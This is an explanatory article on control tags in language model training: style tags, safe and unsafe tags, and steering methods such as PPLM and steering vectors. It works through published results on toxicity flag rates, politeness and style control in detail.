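# Style tags and safety tags for controlling what language models say

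## How a tag steers what a language model writes

A control token, or tag, is a short marker that developers add to a language model's training text to label some property of that text, such as a calm tone or its origin in a product review. When an operator later gives the trained model the tag for the kind of text they want, the model tends to write text of that kind. A style tag names a tone or manner, such as "calm" or "hostile". A safe tag records only that a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, judged the text safe, and it has a matching unsafe tag. Researchers used such markers in 2016 to choose between polite and familiar pronouns in machine translation. By 2020 a chatbot team was using them to reduce offensive replies, and since 2025 other teams have added them to pretraining data as warnings of harmful content.

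Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) set out to make a chatbot safer. It had been pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from the forum site Reddit, then fine-tuned on a few much smaller sets of conversations written by paid crowdworkers.

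Decoding turns the probabilities into text. A program can draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, or always take the most probable one. Beam search, which is common in chatbots, keeps several partial replies at each step (ten in Xu and colleagues' case), extends them all, and retains the most probable. With any of these methods, the probabilities depend on the text the model has been given so far, including any tag.

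### One tag, in training and in use

Suppose a training conversation contains the remark "I was in Vienna last month" and the reply "The Habsburgs ruled from there for centuries." In ordinary fine-tuning, the model reads the remark and learns to predict the reply. To add a tag, developers first use a classifier to label the reply, in this case as "Knowledgeable". A script then appends a separator and the word "Knowledgeable" to the remark. The reply and the training procedure stay the same.

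At generation time there is no reply to classify yet, so the operator sets the tag by hand. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) gives sample replies from a chatbot trained in this way on 217 styles. In one example, the other speaker has just mentioned enjoying some food while listening to Bach. Under "Knowledgeable" the model wrote: "Bach is a great composer. He was born in Bavaria, Germany." Under "Open" it asked what kind of music the speaker liked, and under "Businesslike" what they did for a living. Bach was actually born in Thuringia. The "Knowledgeable" tag only made the reply sound knowledgeable, because the training labels had recorded style and not accuracy.

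The name for this is conditional training. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write it as a small change to the usual formula, with *c* for the tag and *x* for the text:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The training objective doesn't directly reward following a tag, so a model learns to rely on one only because it helps predict the text. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a model on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each tagged for six properties: length, theme, sentiment, personal voice, professional style and heavy use of adjectives. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was 24.4 for a model without tags and 23.3 for the tagged model given the right values. Reversing the personal voice tag raised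 it to 27.5, but reversing the sentiment tag raised it only to 24.3. The sentiment labels were less accurate because Ficler and Goldberg gave every sentence the star rating of its review, even sentences that praised one thing about a bad film. The model probably relied less on the sentiment tag because it was less useful for predicting the text.

They also compared the tagged model with a separate model trained only on sentences of the wanted kind. The separate model predicted better with one or two properties and plenty of matching text. As the number of properties grew, it had too little matching text to train on, and the tagged model predicted better.

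### The arithmetic of a tag

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a tag on any particular reply:

p(reply | context, tag) ∝ p(reply | context) × p(tag | context, reply)

The left side is the probability of a reply given the tag. On the right, the first factor is the probability of the reply without the tag, and the second is the probability that the labelling classifier would give that reply this tag. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right side by p(tag | context), which is the same for every reply, gives the actual probabilities.

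Take the remark "My brother never returns my tools", the tag "calm", and, for simplicity, only three possible replies. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Probability without tag | Probability of the label "calm" | Product | Probability with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brothers do that." | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 35% |
| "Maybe ask for them back this weekend." | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 64% |
| "Your brother is a thief and an idiot." | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1% |

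The tag has doubled the chance of the friendly suggestion and nearly removed the insult. But it works by reweighting the model's untagged probabilities, so a strong enough context can override it. If the conversation turns abusive, the untagged probabilities might become 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, in the same order. With the middle column unchanged, the tagged probabilities are then 34%, 26% and 40%. The tag has cut the insult's probability by more than half, but the insult is still the most likely reply, and beam search would tend to pick it.

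Some methods compute the two factors separately during decoding, so they can strengthen the second. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) applies the identity token by token and raises the second factor to a power. With a power of 2, the probability of the insult in the abusive conversation falls to about 2%. The paper points out that the second factor can be as crude as a scan for forbidden words, giving 1 if there are none. A blocklist is then the limiting case, in which the factor is always 0 or 1. The strength of a tag learned in training can't be adjusted this way unless its designers build that in.

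The identity is exact for the training data but only approximate for a model trained on it. Its second factor also refers to the label the classifier assigned, which may not match the text's actual style. If the classifier labels sarcastic text as calm, a perfectly trained model will produce sarcasm when given the calm tag.

### From polite German to chatbots

German has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and English text often doesn't show which one to use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, used rules based on pronouns and imperative verbs to label German film subtitles as familiar or polite. For half of the labelled sentences, they added a matching tag to the end of the English sentence. They left the rest untagged so that the system would still work without a tag. They also gave half of the neutral sentences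 a tag at random, so that the system would learn to ignore the tag where nobody was being addressed.

Their test used 2,000 English sentences containing some form of "you". The system produced 351 polite translations without a tag, 1,728 with the polite tag, and 28 with the informal tag. The translation of "Give me the telephone!" changed from *Gib mir* to *Geben Sie mir*. "You foolish boy" came out as *Du dummer Junge* whatever the tag, since hardly anyone calls a person a foolish boy in the polite form. This is a milder case of the problem with the abusive conversation in the worked example. The tag multiplies the untagged probability of a polite version, so when that probability is close to zero, the result is still small.

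Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, applied the idea to conversation, training on film scripts labeled by a politeness classifier. They made the degree of politeness adjustable by using a single politeness tag and scaling its internal vector by the classifier's score for the reply, from 0 for rude to 1 for polite. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the replies 3.70 for politeness at the top setting, 3.15 in the middle and 1.19 at the bottom. An earlier version with separate tags for polite, neutral and rude had a narrower range, scoring 3.52, 3.09 and 2.93. Raters scored the quality of the polite replies at 3.39, against 3.42 for the same model without tags, a difference that was not statistically significant.

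Another approach leaves training unchanged and raises or lowers the probability of chosen words during decoding. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) compared this with conditional training in a small chatbot. Boosting words such as "how" and "what" to get more questions sometimes produced "What???????", while discouraging those words also discouraged statements like "I'm learning how to knit". Conditional training only required labeling each reply by whether it contained a question mark.

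Conditional training also had failures in these tests. A tag for repetitiveness did not work because the training conversations held too few repetitive replies. A tag for how closely a reply related to the previous remark had only a weak effect. Decoding controls worked for both repetitiveness and relatedness. So a tag needs plenty of examples with and without the trait, and a label that the model can connect with the wording.

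Keskar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, trained CTRL, a language model that was large for its time, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of training text. They used tags from the start of training instead of adding them in fine-tuning. Given the opening "A knife" and the tag for horror stories, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. With the tag for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." In 2020, Xu and colleagues applied the method to safety. They used a classifier to tag each training reply as safe or unsafe, and at test time they always gave the model the safe tag.

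### Who sets the tag

In all of these systems, the operator puts the tag in the input and the model writes text to match. Developers have since found two other uses for tags, each based on a different part of Bayes' rule.

A model can predict the tag itself before it answers. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned a model on answers that began with one marker if they were refusals and another if they were not. For a new request, the model assigns the refusal marker a probability, and the decoding program writes the marker only if that probability exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. That probability is p(tag | context), the divisor that cancels out when one is only comparing replies. In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model rejects the premise and names H. G. Wells as the author when the threshold is low,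 but answers "1952" when it is high.

A tag can also serve as a warning that the operator doesn't request and that never appears in the output. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages of their pretraining text. A modified beam search called SafeBeam checks how probable the marker is as the next token after each partial reply, and drops the replies for which it is high. This probability is p(tag | context, reply so far), the second factor of the identity, and it comes from the model's own predictions, without a separate classifier. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same method, gives the insertion rate as 5% at each position in a flagged text. A well-calibrated model should therefore give the marker a probability of only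 about 5% even in the middle of plainly harmful text, so "high" has to be judged relative to that figure.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to get are metadata, the facts that come with a text. Keskar and colleagues used the source of each document, such as a Reddit forum or a web address, and Ficler and Goldberg could tell from the review site which reviewers were professional critics. Such labels are plentiful but cover only what someone recorded.

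People can supply the remaining labels, in small amounts. Niu and Bansal trained their politeness classifier on about 5,500 requests that human annotators had scored, drawn from Wikipedia editors and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For the 217 styles, crowdworkers received a style and then wrote a remark to fit it.

To cover millions of examples, developers train a classifier on the human labels and use it to tag everything else. The classifier often has to tag text unlike any it was trained on. When trained on the Wikipedia requests alone, Niu and Bansal's classifier was right 85% of the time on other Wikipedia requests and 70% on those from Stack Exchange. They then used the full version on film dialogue, which is even less like the training text. In a random sample of its scores, "they were in a car accident" got 0.10, close to the rude end. Maini and colleagues had a commercial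 language model score a sample of web text for harm from 0 to 5, used two cheaper models to score the full collection, and kept the higher of the two scores. Keeping the higher score catches more harmful text but presumably also flags more harmless text.

### Counting unsafe replies

Researchers also use classifiers to test the result. The flag rate is the share of a model's replies that a toxicity classifier or a word list marks as unsafe. Xu and colleagues had each model reply to 2,000 conversation openings from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a set of polite chats between crowdworkers, then checked the replies with both a classifier and a word list.

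As a baseline for these rates, the classifier flagged 16.5% of the human replies on Reddit and 3.9% of those in ConvAI2. The two detectors can also disagree widely. When the chatbot DialoGPT replied to the Reddit openings, the word list flagged 0.1% of its replies and the classifier flagged 21.4%. Xu and colleagues point out that a system will look perfect if it screens its replies with the same classifier that later scores them, so they trust only human judges for such systems. A tagged model may have a weaker form of this advantage when the classifier that labelled its training text resembles the one that scores its output.

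Ordinary openings also don't show how a model responds when someone tries to provoke it. In an adversarial test, people or programs try to get unsafe replies from the model. Assistants are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Xu and colleagues built their test from 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had goaded chatbots, and three people judged each new reply. Before any safety training, their chatbot had a flag rate of 1.8% on the ConvAI2 openings, but the judges accepted only 55% of its replies in the adversarial test.

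## Training a chatbot to follow style tags

A chatbot pretrained on the posts of millions of Reddit users can change tone from one reply to the next. Smith and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, wanted to make such a model keep to one style at a time, chosen from a list of 217. They started from a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters. Their main difficulty was that their four datasets of ordinary text conversations had no style labels, and their one labeled dataset contained only conversations about photographs.

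### Styles from conversations about photographs

The labelled dataset came from *Image-Chat* (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018). For each photograph, the researchers picked two styles at random from a list of 215, one for each speaker, and asked crowdworkers to write a short conversation that kept to the styles and was engaging to read. In one example, a "Fearful" speaker hears something in the woods, and a "Miserable" one answers that it was probably a wolf "coming to eat us because you talk too much". The finished dataset has about 202,000 conversations. (Two more labels, "Crude" and "Earnest", turn up in a handful of them, which is how Smith and colleagues arrived at 217.)

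The list divides into positive styles such as "Calm" and "Sweet", neutral ones such as "Formal" and "Sarcastic", and negative ones such as "Hostile" and "Cruel". The division is sometimes odd, since "Aggressive" counts as neutral and "Shy" as negative.

Separate annotators checked a sample of the messages and found that 83.1% clearly fitted the assigned style. The rest aren't necessarily mistakes, since short replies often give the writer no chance to show a style. The styles did shape the wording. Shuster and colleagues built a model to pick the real reply out of 100 candidates. It was right 36.5% of the time when given the photograph and the conversation so far, and 50.3% of the time when also given the speaker's style.

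Smith and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on Image-Chat with tags and on the four text datasets without tags. The chatbot sometimes talked about photographs when there were none, and the tags had little effect outside Image-Chat. A style classifier recognised the target style in 16.7% of the model's replies when it continued Image-Chat conversations, but in only 5.7% when it continued conversations from BlendedSkillTalk, one of the text datasets. The model had probably learned to connect the tags with talk about pictures, because they appeared only in the Image-Chat training data.

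### Labels from a classifier that is usually wrong

The researchers dropped Image-Chat from the fine-tuning and used it only to train a classifier to label style. They took a copy of the same 2.7-billion-parameter model, added a layer that gives each style a score, and trained it on the second and third messages of each conversation. They left out the first message because it depends most on the photograph. The classifier reads each message together with the one before it, because whether a remark is sarcastic can depend on what it answers. On test conversations from Image-Chat, it identified the assigned style 13.0% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing.

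They then used this classifier to label the style of every message in the four text datasets. The fine-tuned model was much better at matching the target style. On BlendedSkillTalk conversations, the share of replies in that style rose from 5.7% to 14.0% when all styles came up equally often, and to 27.8% when they came up as often as in the training data.

The classifier's 13% accuracy understates how good its labels are, partly because many of the styles are near-synonyms. "Sympathetic", "Empathetic", "Compassionate", "Caring" and "Kind" are five separate styles, and a classifier that answers "Caring" for a message written as "Kind" is marked wrong. Some of the original messages would also fit several styles. A crowdworker assigned "Peaceful" wrote "I'm so thankful for this delicious food", for which "Appreciative" seems at least as good a label.

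A tag leads the chatbot to produce whatever kind of text the classifier tends to label with it, so the classifier's consistency matters more than its agreement with the crowdworkers' instructions.

The labels look consistent with the kind of conversation in each dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker explains a topic using Wikipedia articles. The classifier labelled 17.5% of messages in this dataset "Knowledgeable" and 10.1% "Scholarly". In EmpatheticDialogues, one speaker describes an emotional situation and the other responds with sympathy. The most common label was "Emotional" for the first speaker and "Sympathetic" for the second.

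Smith and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped the model predict real replies. For a version trained with tags on most of its examples, perplexity on the BlendedSkillTalk test set fell from 10.15 without a tag to 9.44 with the classifier's label for the reply. The model had therefore learned something from the labels, but not necessarily style. The classifier based each label on the reply itself, and a label such as "mentions a dog" would lower perplexity too. The test with human judges, described below, is better evidence on that point.

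Another classifier predicted the style of a reply from the previous message alone, with 2.1% accuracy. Using its predictions as tags raised perplexity to 11.14, which was worse than using no tag. So a system that picks its own tag from the user's last message would often pick a bad one, at least with a classifier this weak.

### Leaving out a quarter of the tags

Smith and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of the chatbot with the tag on every example, one with it on 75% of examples, and one without it. For the 75% version, the training program chose at random whether to include the tag on each example. This method, called tag dropout, gives the model practice at working without a tag, as did the sentences that Sennrich and colleagues left untagged.

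The table gives results for conversations from BlendedSkillTalk, with target styles in the same proportions as in the training data. A separate, smaller chatbot measured the perplexity of the generated replies. Higher perplexity means the text was less predictable to that chatbot.

| Training examples with a tag | Replies in the target style, tag given | Perplexity, tag given | Perplexity, no tag given |
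|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.8% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| 75% | 23.2% | 4.17 | 3.76 |
| None | – | – | 3.63 |

When given no tag, the version trained with a tag on every example wrote noticeably less ordinary replies than the version trained without tags. Dropping a quarter of the tags during training closed about two-thirds of that gap but lowered style control by 4.6 percentage points. On real human replies, dropping tags closed only about 40% of the gap in perplexity. Without a tag, perplexity was 10.29 for the fully tagged version, 10.15 for the version trained with 75% of the tags, and 9.93 for the untagged version.

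*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) later found the same problem in pretraining, and an easier remedy. The tag was each document's web address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the address on every document averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when used without one, against 55.7 for an ordinary model. Mixing in 10% of documents without addresses raised the average to 56.4, and saving those documents for the last tenth of training raised it to 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the drop from 55.7 to 50.3 is large, and both methods more than reversed it.

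Tags seem to help a model predict text only when they are present at test time. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated by formal grammars. Models trained with tags predicted this text better than models trained without them when the test text included tags, and about equally well when it didn't.

### Two rival methods

Smith and colleagues compared tags with two other ways of controlling style. In one, a retrieval model picked a suitable reply from the training conversations, and the generator restyled it, given the conversation and the target style. They hoped that starting from a relevant reply would leave the generator with mainly the style to handle. They ran this comparison with their first training recipe, before they had labelled the text datasets. On BlendedSkillTalk conversations, 3.3% of the restyled replies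 matched the target style, compared with 5.7% of replies from a tagged model without retrieval. On Image-Chat the figures were 15.8% and 16.7%.

A sample conversation shows one way the generator failed. The retrieved reply was "My weekend was pretty okay. Did anything special happen for you?" Under the tag "Rustic (Rural)", the generator copied this reply word for word and added "(I live in the country)".

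The other rival steers the model while it writes. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), usually shortened to PPLM, the language model's weights stay fixed and a small classifier reads its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Before each new token, the program works out how to change the stored activations so that the classifier gives a higher probability to the wanted attribute *a*. With *H* for the stored activations and Δ*H* for the change, which starts at zero, the update is:

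ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH)

The gradient g is the direction in which the classifier's log-probability rises fastest, α sets the step size, and γ controls how much the program evens out large and small gradients. The program takes 3 to 10 such steps and then draws the next token. These steps alone produce text that scores well with the classifier but reads badly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities far from the original ones, and blended the altered and original probabilities before drawing the token.

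PPLM rests on the same identity as a tag but applies it during decoding. A user can attach a new classifier without retraining the language model, adjust the strength of the steering, or reverse the gradient to steer away from an attribute, as Dathathri and colleagues did with toxicity. In tests on positive and negative sentiment, human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of passages from the unaltered GPT-2 model and 39.6% of steered passages. This rose to 73.7% when the program wrote several steered passages and kept the one its classifier scored highest. In a direct comparison with Keskar and colleagues' CTRL, PPLM reached 70.0% and CTRL 76.7%.

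Smith and colleagues rebuilt PPLM on their own chatbot and compared it with the version trained with 75% tags.

| Task | Method | Replies in the target style | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | Tags | 82.2% | 3.0 |
| | PPLM | 76.7% | 69.4 |
| 217 conversational styles | Tags | 7.1% | 1.7 |
| | PPLM | 1.7% | 45.6 |

PPLM came close to the tagged model with two sentiments but did little better than chance with 217 styles. Its 1.7% came from choosing the best of ten steered replies, and a single steered reply matched the target style only 0.7% of the time. The tagged model's 7.1% is lower than in the earlier tests because both methods had to continue from the first three words of a real reply, which already had its own style.

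The comparison may still favour the tags. The classifier that scored the 217 styles seems to have also labelled the tagged model's training text, so that model was trained on its scorer's labels. PPLM was guided by a simpler classifier. A classifier trained on other data scored the film reviews, and the gap there was small, though choosing between two sentiments is also a far easier task. For the film reviews, PPLM needed 0.4 hours of training, compared with 10.5 for the tagged model.

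The delay is a serious problem in conversation, and two of PPLM's inventors soon looked for a way to avoid it. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to the chatbot DialoGPT with six attributes, including positive tone, questions and sport. PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token on a single graphics card, so they used it only to write example replies, then trained a small add-on module for each attribute on those examples. The modules took 0.123 seconds per token and controlled the replies better than PPLM. Separate classifiers recognised the wanted attribute in 70.0% of the modules' replies, against 49.5% of PPLM's.

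Researchers have since found ways to steer activations that take much less computation. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on text with some trait and on text without it. A program computes the vector once and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations at each token. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing preferences on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. The vectors controlled formal tone and bullet points well, but not rhyme or screenplay format. Control also weakened as they combined more vectors, up to four.

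Today's models also follow plain requests, so an operator can ask for a style in the prompt. Like a tag, a prompt is text placed in the context, but it can use any words. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), prompting scored 3.10 out of 4 on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over targets in personality, sentiment and language, while the best steering method scored 2.56. The gap was widest for narrow targets, such as expressing enthusiasm with the word "hooray". On these, prompting still scored around 3, while plain difference vectors fell to 0.07.

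A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) suggests that the popular steering methods do worse than prompting because they fail to reproduce this pattern. The paper's method learns how strongly to change the activations at each token, and it compares favourably with prompting on two of its three benchmarks. Smith and colleagues found that text in the context worked better than altered activations, and that advantage has mostly held up, although it may not last.

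### Whether people noticed the style

A classifier's score is weak evidence of what a person would notice. Smith and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers chat with the models, guess which of five styles the model was meant to show, and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. Each row of the table is based on 110 to 130 conversations.

| Training examples with a tag | Tag given in the chat | Raters picked the intended style | Human-like | Engaging |
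|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 41.3% | 3.86 | 3.87 |
| 75% | Yes | 34.9% | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 75% | No | 18.2% | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| None | No | 14.2% | 4.06 | 4.04 |

Raters guessing at random would pick the right style 20% of the time, and their scores for the untagged models were near or somewhat below that. With a tag, raters did about twice as well as guessing, but they still picked the wrong style more often than the right one. The choice of styles also favoured the models, because Smith and colleagues used ten that were frequent in the training data and didn't overlap much, such as "Businesslike", "Sympathetic" and "Youthful". Five were positive and five neutral, so the test included no negative styles.

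Rarer styles would probably have done worse. When every style was tested equally often, the classifier gave the 75% version a success rate of 11.7%, half its rate for the natural mix of styles. The rate was 14.7% for positive styles and 9.2% for negative ones. The more often a style occurred in training, the more reliably the model produced it, with a correlation of 0.66. Smith and colleagues suggest showing the model extra examples of the rare styles, but didn't try it.

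The tag made the 75% version seem less human, lowering its rating from 4.10 to 3.77, a statistically significant difference. Ratings for empathy, relevance and engagement did not differ significantly between any of the models. Smith and colleagues don't test why the tag lowered the humanness rating. Perhaps it did so because it stayed the same for a whole conversation, and few people are "Businesslike" or "Emotional" in every sentence regardless of what the other person says.

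When used without a tag, the 75% version was rated about as human and engaging as the version trained without tags. The fully tagged version was not rated without a tag, so it is unclear how much dropout contributed to this result.

### What the tags changed

Smith and colleagues describe "style" in their model as a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and habits of word choice. In one of their random samples, the other speaker said that mermaids are real and that she had seen one with red hair. With the style "Knowledgeable", the model answered, "Red hair is a recessive allele on chromosome 16. It is very rare." With "Wishful", it said it hoped to see one in person some day.

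Tags often changed the model's description of itself as well as its tone. "Businesslike" replies mention working in finance or as an accountant. When asked about plans after graduation, the "Narcissistic" model replied that it expected to be a millionaire. This happened because many of the crowdworkers who wrote the original messages acted out a style by inventing a person who would have it, so the classifier learned to recognise that person's opinions and circumstances along with the tone. Madotto and colleagues saw a related pattern in their add-on modules, which relied on a few words such as "horrible" and "terrible" for a negative tone.

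At other times a tag did almost nothing. When someone asked for a recommendation, the model suggested finding someone on Yelp. Its replies under "Youthful", "Absentminded", "Earnest" and "Humble" were identical except that two ended with an exclamation mark. When a speaker mentioned studying English, the "Angry" reply began "That's great!" and then admitted to being bad at the subject. An angry answer to a friendly remark is improbable to begin with, like the polite form of "You foolish boy", so the model had few likely replies that fit the tag.

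Smith and colleagues suggest that control over style might lower toxicity, but they didn't count offensive replies under any tag or run an adversarial test. They removed five conversations from their published samples because the text was potentially offensive, but didn't say which tags were involved. In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020) simplified the tags with safety in mind for a later chatbot that talked about images. They replaced the exact style with one of two broad tags, "positive/neutral" or "negative", for 75% of the training images. An operator could then rule out the whole negative group with a single tag, without choosing among the many pleasant styles.

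## Style tags compared with a plain safe tag

Smith and colleagues expected some styles to make a chatbot less toxic. A month later, Xu and colleagues tested this by training chatbots with style tags and with safe and unsafe tags, then counting the offensive replies under each. By one of their two automatic measures, the tag "calm" gave safer replies than the tag "safe".

These chatbots had 400 million parameters because the team judged that so many experiments would take too much compute at 2.7 billion. They learned only from Reddit, without the later fine-tuning on polite conversations. A classifier like Smith and colleagues' supplied the style labels. The researchers then measured how often a toxicity classifier and a word list each flagged the chatbots' replies to Reddit openings.

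| Tag | Kind | Flag rate, classifier | Flag rate, word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | positive style | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Casual | neutral style | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Cheerful | positive style | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Neutral | neutral style | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Safe | safety | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Formal | neutral style | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Relaxed | positive style | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| No tag | – | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Angry | negative style | 65.7% | 55.8% |
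| Unsafe | safety | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Hostile | negative style | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | negative style | 85.9% | 37.2% |

Without a tag, the model was about as offensive as the Reddit users it had learned from. The safe tag cut the classifier's flag rate by 62%, and the style tag "calm" cut it by 76%. Replies tagged "hostile" or "cruel" were also flagged more often than those tagged "unsafe". More than half of the "angry" replies contained a word from the word list, while nearly half of the "cruel" replies were flagged by the classifier without containing any.

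The "relaxed" tag was an exception among the positive styles. Replies with this tag contained listed words more than twice as often as replies from the untagged model. An operator could hardly have guessed this from the name, since the similar-sounding "casual" was among the safest tags.

### How much could be chance

Xu and colleagues don't give the number of openings behind these figures, but their usual set had 2,000. If they used that many here, the classifier flagged 76 replies under "calm" and 122 under "safe". The standard error of a difference measures how much it would typically vary by chance, and chance alone produces a gap of two standard errors or more about 5% of the time. The next table compares each positive or neutral style with the safe tag. A minus sign means the style had the lower flag rate.

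| Style | Classifier, difference in points | In standard errors | Word list, difference in points | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −2.3 | 3.4 | +1.1 | 2.9 |
| Casual | −1.8 | 2.6 | +0.8 | 2.2 |
| Cheerful | −1.2 | 1.7 | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Neutral | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Formal | +0.6 | 0.8 | +1.3 | 3.3 |
| Relaxed | +6.9 | 7.5 | +8.4 | 12.3 |

The classifier's preference for "calm" is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its preference for "cheerful" could well be. The calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent because the published figures are only totals. Both models presumably answered the same openings, so comparing their replies opening by opening would probably give somewhat smaller standard errors.

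Picking the best style after seeing the results can make it look better than it is. If all six styles really had the safe tag's flag rate of 6.1%, the lowest score among them would typically be about 5.4%. "Calm" scored much lower than that, and a gap as large as its gap from the safe tag would appear by chance in six comparisons only about 0.5% of the time. But the style classifier covered 215 styles, and Xu and colleagues don't say how they chose the nine in the table. If they had tried all 215 and shown the most striking, the same calculation would give about 17%. Nothing suggests that they did this, but the possibility means that the result for "calm" needed a second test on fresh openings, which the paper doesn't report.

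On average, the six styles did no better than the safe tag. Their average flag rate was 6.5% by the classifier and 2.9% by the word list, against 6.1% and 0.9% for "safe". Leaving out "relaxed" lowers the averages to 5.1% and 1.6%. The evidence therefore favours only a couple of the styles, and an operator would have to measure a style's flag rate before relying on it.

Standard errors of this kind also leave out variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points can behave somewhat differently, and testing them on more openings wouldn't average that out. The paper appears to report one trained model of each kind.

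### The word list disagrees

The safe tag beat every style except "neutral" on the word list measure, leading "calm" by 2.9 standard errors. The two measures give opposite results on which tag is better, and neither result looks like noise.

Combining the two detectors' figures partly settles the conflict. At most 3.8% + 2.0% = 5.8% of "calm" replies set off at least one detector, and the share is that high only if no reply set off both. For the safe tag the share is at least 6.1%, because the classifier alone flagged that many. "Calm" therefore has fewer replies flagged by either detector, although in the worst case the margin is too small to mean much. The true margin is probably larger, because a toxicity classifier will usually flag swearing too.

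The same figures show that at least 5.2% of replies with the safe tag contained no listed word but were still classified as offensive, compared with at most 3.8% for "calm". The safe tag was therefore better at removing swear words, while "calm" was better at removing other offensive content. Which matters more depends on the product. A company worried about screenshots of a swearing chatbot might reasonably prefer the safe tag.

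A filtering experiment in the same paper suggests that the model learned the safe tag about as well as the tag's labels allowed, so poor learning probably doesn't explain why the tag lost. A model that has learned a safe tag perfectly should give the same replies with the tag as a model trained only on the safe examples, because both learn from the replies that the labelling classifier called safe. Xu and colleagues trained another 400-million-parameter model after removing every example in which either the remark or the reply set off a safety classifier, which left about 70% of the data. The classifier flagged 5.8% of this model's replies and the word list flagged 1.1%, very close to the tagged model's 6.1% and 0.9%.

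The plain safe tag may have had an advantage in this comparison, because the classifier that scored the results resembled the one that had labelled the tag's training text. The style classifier was not trained to judge safety.

### A tag for gendered words

Xu and colleagues didn't report flag rates for style tags on their 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. They fine-tuned it with safe and unsafe tags and, in a separate experiment meant to reduce gender bias, with tags that record whether a reply contains gendered words such as "he" or "queen". A script checked each training reply against a list of male and female words and gave it one of four tags: neither kind, female only, male only, or both. At test time the operator used the "neither kind" tag.

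| 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot | Reddit, classifier | Reddit, word list | Polite chats, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 10.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Safe tag | 8.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| "No gendered words" tag | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

On Reddit openings, the safe tag removed a fifth of the flagged replies, and the gendered-word tag removed almost half, even though its training text had no safety labels. The gap between the two tags is 3.4 standard errors, as large as the gap between "calm" and "safe" in the smaller model. On the polite ConvAI2 openings, the two tags did about equally well, with 10 and 14 flagged replies out of 2,000.

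The other settings of the gendered-word tag are a useful control because they use the same trained model. With the tag set to "female only", "male only" or "both", the classifier flagged 9.8%, 8.6% and 9.6% of replies to the Reddit openings, all close to the untagged 10.0%. So the extra training did little by itself, and the low figure came from asking for replies without gendered words. Asking for such replies also reduced the share containing a male word from 10.4% to 4.4%, and the share containing a female word from 2.7% to 1.5%.

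Perplexity on the polite conversations rose modestly, from 8.8 to 9.7, perhaps partly because real people do use gendered words. Crowdworkers split evenly when asked whether they would rather have a long conversation with the tagged chatbot or the untagged version. Xu and colleagues recommended using the method in any case.

However, the safe tag in this comparison was rather weak. It cut flags by only 20% when the large model learned it in fine-tuning, compared with 62% when the small model learned it from the start. The fine-tuning conversations were mostly clean, so if the large model learned the tag from them, it saw few unsafe replies to contrast with the safe ones. Gendered words are common in polite talk, so the other tag had plenty of examples with and without them. The large model's results show that a tag with no safety labels can beat a safe tag, but not that it would beat a well-trained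 safe tag.

### Replies to people who provoke the model

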